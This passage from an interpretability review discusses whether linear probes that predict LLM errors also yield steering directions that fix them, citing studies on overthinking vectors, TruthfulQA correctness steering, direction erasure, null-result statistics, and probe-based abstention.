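Suppose 100 wrong answers each need a correction of length 1 to their activations, and the corrections are all at right angles to one another. The single vector closest to all of them is their average, which has a length of only 0.1. Adding it to the activations for every answer removes 1% of the total squared error. A probe might still detect a sign of uncertainty that all 100 answers share, and steering could remove that sign without supplying any of the corrections.

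A probe may also predict errors by recognising hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76. The model's confidence in its tokens gave an AUROC of 0.52.

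On a second set of harder puzzles, Kirin combined this confidence with facts about each puzzle, such as the length of its proof and which option was correct. The combination predicted errors as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.68 for both. If a direction represents difficulty, steering along it may make the model treat a hard puzzle as an easy one without making the puzzle any easier. But the probe also detected something besides difficulty, since it scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same puzzle 74% of the time.

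Medical questions are a fairer test of steering, because the model gets some wrong despite being able to answer them. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each exam question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu classed the wrong ones as "overthinking", since the model could evidently answer the question. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, not far above the 66.7% it would get by always guessing the more common class. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

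Liu tried 29 ways of steering on up to 1,273 new questions, including mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once, several directions at once, and vectors computed at the end of the prompt. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with vectors that pointed from each type of error towards correct answers changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4). Steering with the part these vectors had in common, which points from errors in general towards correct answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

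The probe also couldn't identify the questions on which steering would help. Its confidence had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering.

Liu attributes this to overlap between the overthinking direction and the processing the model needs to answer the question. A "specificity ratio" measures how much of an error vector is particular to that type of error. It was 0.119 for overthinking, so about 88% of the vector was shared with the general difference between correct and wrong answers. For refusal, which Liu could steer, it was 0.999. This comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two behaviours. A vector from one type of wrong answer to correct answers will also resemble a vector from all wrong answers to correct ones. However, shuffling the error types gave a higher ratio, 0.370, so this expected resemblance doesn't explain all of the overlap.

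Erasing the direction is a more direct way to test whether the model uses it. Liu removed each activation's component along the overthinking direction $\hat{d}$, which has length 1:

$$h' = h - (\hat{d} \cdot h)\,\hat{d} .$$

Erasing the overthinking direction $\hat{d}$ lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing ten random directions, one at a time, changed it by an average of +0.3 points. If later layers did not use the overthinking direction, erasing it should have had no more effect than erasing a random one. But erasing it also removes any part of the activations' shared offset along $\hat{d}$, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with overthinking. Subtracting the average activation first would avoid this problem.

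One of Liu's methods, a small neural network that calculated a different shift for each activation, did raise accuracy by 2.8 points. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104. We would expect such a gain if different questions need different corrections. However, the p-value was 0.025, which is weak evidence after so many attempts with other methods.

### A correctness direction that did steer

Steering for correctness can work. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a correctness probe on TruthfulQA and added its weights to the residual stream of Qwen2 7B. They tested strengths from −5 to 5 on 617 new questions. The error rate fell steadily by 9.1 points, from 61% at one end of the range to 52% at the other. A random direction changed the error rate by only −0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the probe's changed it by −0.3.

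The 9.1-point difference in error rate is between steering away from correct answers and steering towards them. The error rate was 56% without steering, and steering towards correct answers lowered it by about 4 points. Across the six models tested, this difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

Steering probably worked here and failed in ChainSearch because the types of question differ. A model may well have learned both the true answer to a TruthfulQA question and the popular false one. A constant shift can then be enough to move it towards the true answer, without any intermediate calculation.

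The same experiments also suggest that the direction reflects TruthfulQA more than correctness in general. Cho and colleagues applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to three other question sets. The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model, so for some models they did worse than guessing. They didn't test whether the steering effect carries over to other questions.

They also call the direction necessary, because erasing it reduced the detection AUROC to about 0.5. That shows that probes depend on the direction, but not that the model does. Testing whether the model does requires measuring its answers after the erasure, as Liu did.

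### What a null result can prove

If steering has no effect, this directly shows only that the vector failed at the locations and strengths tested. Another vector might have worked, as the ridge probes did where the unregularised ones failed. In Kirin's model, the probe weights and the mean difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, so the failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

Even this limited conclusion requires evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect. Han and colleagues' steering experiment failed a check they had set in advance, so they don't treat its result as evidence for or against the idea that the model had already decided on an answer. They are equally cautious about a probe that didn't train reliably, since its failure doesn't show that the information was missing.

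In their main probing experiment, they ran a good check of this kind by planting an artificial answer signal in the activations, which the probe still found when the signal was at a tenth of its full strength. The equivalent for steering is to show that the same procedure can change a behaviour known to be steerable, as Liu did with refusal. That rules out a fault in the code, but the overthinking vector could still have been poor.

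Kirin's steering experiments tried seven kinds of direction: the probe weights, a rescaled version of them, the mean difference, the gradient of a probe's score, and the outputs of three small trained networks. None consistently raised the success rate, but this is weak evidence that steering cannot help, because the strength was at most 0.02, Kirin steered only the last token of the prompt, and several tests used only six tasks. In one of the larger tests, with four answers to each of 12 tasks, the model got 23 of 48 right with a direction from a trained network, 22 with a random direction and 21 without steering. A test of that size could easily miss a true gain of ten percentage points.

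Large numbers of runs can also be misleading if they reuse the same questions. Jia and Mu report that steering changed the model's behaviour in none of 726 runs in which it had ignored the error, and conclude that the true rate is below about 0.4%. Those runs appear to be 66 examples, each tested at 11 strengths. Seeing no changes in 66 independent examples would only rule out rates above about 4%. Liu calculates that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if steering gained 2.5 points. But the 29 methods used related vectors on the same model and largely the same questions, so they aren't 29 independent tests.

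A null result is more informative if steering clearly changed the output but didn't improve it. In three of Liu's settings, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, and the changes did at least as much harm as good. Steering was therefore strong enough to affect the model, and the problem must be what it changed. In the ChainSearch results, steering also altered the solutions without making more of them correct.

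### Using a probe to withhold answers

A probe can be useful even if steering along its direction doesn't control the property it reads. For example, a probe that predicts which answers are likely to be wrong is enough to decide when a model should abstain. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe in a similar way in their PopQA test, to select the questions on which to steer the model towards "I don't know".

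Liu's correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.61 on new medical questions, but it was still useful for choosing which answers to withhold. The model was right about 66.8% of the time when it answered every question, and 72.3% of the time when it gave only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest. Out of 1,000 questions, this would reduce the number of wrong answers given from 332 to 166, whereas withholding 400 answers at random would leave 199. The model would also withhold about 234 correct answers.

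Other methods may do as well as a probe or better. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.64, although the changed prompt also lowered its accuracy. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points without withholding any answers, but it used ten times the compute. A probe's main advantage is that it needs only one answer.

Kirin's results are similar. With 70% of answers kept, accuracy was 92.6% when a probe on the activations helped to choose them, and 88.4% when the choice depended only on features such as length and token confidence. This probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. The reasoning had often stated the conclusion by then, so the probe was partly evaluating a finished answer. Kirin also tested the earlier probe, which reads only the first 48 tokens. Adding it gave no measurable gain over a method that used the agreement,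 length and confidence of four answers to the same question.

Probes are most useful when a model is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probe for Qwen2 7B reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the model's own estimate of whether an answer was true. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the two approaches did about equally well. Probes need suitable training data to work on new kinds of questions. Training on several sets of questions instead of TruthfulQA alone raised the average AUROC on an unfamiliar set from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2 7B, but left it at 0.50 in GPT-2.
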